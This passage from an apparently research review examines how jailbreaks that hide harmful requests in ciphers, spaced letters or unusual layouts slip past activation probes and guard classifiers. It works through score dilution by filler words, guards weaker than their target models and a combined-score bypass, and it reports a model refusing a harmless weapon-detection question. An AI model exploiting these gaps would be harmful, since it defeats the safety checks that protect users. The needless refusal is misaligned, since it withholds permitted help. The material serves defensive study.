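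The probe therefore detected what the model had understood, whatever the text looked like. This makes it well suited to hidden requests, because a target model seldom gives a useful answer to a request it can't decode. But the ciphers all fit on one line, and the model had learned them through training. A model that reads text arranged in a column by following an instruction may decode it less completely.

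A model can also decode a word without understanding the request. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku handled the name of a weapon with its letters spaced out, as in H E L L O. The model joined the letters internally and activated features (patterns in its activations) linked to the word and then to harmful requests. But it took little account of what the user wanted to do, and it refused even a harmless question about detecting the weapon, though it had answered the same question when the name was spelled normally.

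Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues' *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related case with the opposite result. The word was hidden in the first letters of other words, and the model partly complied with a harmful request. Anthropic explains that the model will comply if it recognises the topic but doesn't recognise that the user wants to make the thing. A probe could make the same two mistakes. Anthropic presents the newer results as preliminary, and neither case involves layout, although the spaced letters are close to vertical text.

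Probes tend to raise false alarms when a harmless text contains a few alarming words. To reduce these, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training, and He and colleagues also require several stretches of text to support the verdict. This creates a further problem for scattered answers, because SpatialJB produces the pattern that these methods suppress, a few harmful words with harmless ones in between.

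Suppose positive scores mean harmful, and each hidden word scores 8 while each filler word scores −1. If two of 16 tokens are hidden words, the average is (2 × 8 − 14 × 1) / 16, or about 0.1, barely positive. He and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could dilute the signal with harmless text. But the model may still represent the whole hidden message while it writes the filler, because it has to produce the next hidden word, and the average would then stay high. Measuring the scores word by word in a scattered answer would show which happens, but neither study did this.

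### Separating the goal from the framing

A detector can also look for signs of the disguise instead of the harmful meaning. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Hiding in Plain Text* for framing, which is the wording and pretext of a request. "How do I repot a fern?" and a scene in which a grandmother teaches a child to repot a fern have the same goal but different framings. Layout differs from framing because it can change the positions of the characters without changing the wording.

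The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite prompts, sometimes changing the framing but keeping the goal, and sometimes changing the goal but keeping the framing. With plain versions added, the dataset had 6,269 prompts. They then trained a small network to split a model's activations into two lists of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing. Prompts with the same goal should have similar goal lists, and likewise for framing.

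The separation was partial. In Llama 3 8B, framing accounted for 22% of the variation in the framing list, and the goal accounted for 18%. Farzam and colleagues don't aim for complete separation, because they expect some of the overlap to help with detection.

Their detector, FrameShield, learns what the framing list looks like for about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags prompts that differ too much from them. With the layer that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, it was 74% to 94% accurate across eight models. JBShield, an earlier detector that also uses activations, was 59% to 75% accurate.

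In a second comparison, FrameShield scores 96% against Llama Guard's 60% with Llama 3 8B, but the comparison may be unfair. Taken at face value, Llama Guard's accuracy and F1 score fit a test with only harmful prompts, while FrameShield's fit a test in which fewer than a fifth of the prompts were harmful.

The threshold is a bigger obstacle to using FrameShield. Farzam and colleagues set it at the 95th percentile of harmless scores, so by design FrameShield flags about 5% of harmless prompts like those it learned from. That is 100 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's last system refused. FrameShield could still be used to select prompts for a better guard to check.

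Researchers could adapt the method by pairing each plain-text request with the same request in several layouts, and by including many timetables and poems among the harmless examples. The existing version may not transfer to layouts. Kirch, Field and Casper compared 10,800 attempts made with 35 attack methods and found that different methods work through different features of the prompt. A probe for harmful meaning is more likely to transfer, because the meaning stays the same when the disguise changes.

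### When the target model reads better than the guard

A hidden request works only if the target model can read it and the guard can't. As target models get better at reading such text, the gap between what they can read and what guards can read widens until guards catch up.

The gap is likely to persist, because operators usually choose guards much smaller than the models they protect. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) reports that larger models lose less of their reasoning ability when they work in a cipher instead of plain text. But larger models don't always handle layouts better, since writing words vertically lowered the performance of the small and large versions of Llama 3 equally.

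*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that filters could reliably detect most of the leading jailbreaks, but attackers can deliberately exploit the gap in ability between a guard and the main model. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production* (2025) describes an attack on commercial chatbots that encodes a request so that the main model can decode it but a lightweight guard can't. The paper concludes that defences should concentrate on preventing harmful outputs. That is sensible for hidden requests, but it doesn't help with hidden answers, which a more capable main model can arrange in more complicated layouts.

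A larger guard would narrow the gap, but running it on every message is expensive. In Anthropic's third system, a small classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one. This saves money on ordinary attacks, but if the small classifier can't read a layout, it may never pass the message to the larger one.

A probe avoids this weakness because it uses the target model's internal state, which reflects how that model reads the text. In Anthropic's last system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The final score is weighted 55% to the probe and 45% to the classifier, so a classifier that can't read the layout could still outweigh the probe. If the probe gave a score of 2 and the classifier gave −4, the final score would be 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 4, or −0.7. With a threshold of 0, the combined system would let through an exchange that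 the probe alone would have flagged.

An operator could reduce this risk by checking other readings, such as the one the user asked for, when the probe score is high. This requires access to the model's activations, which operators who rent a model online normally don't have.
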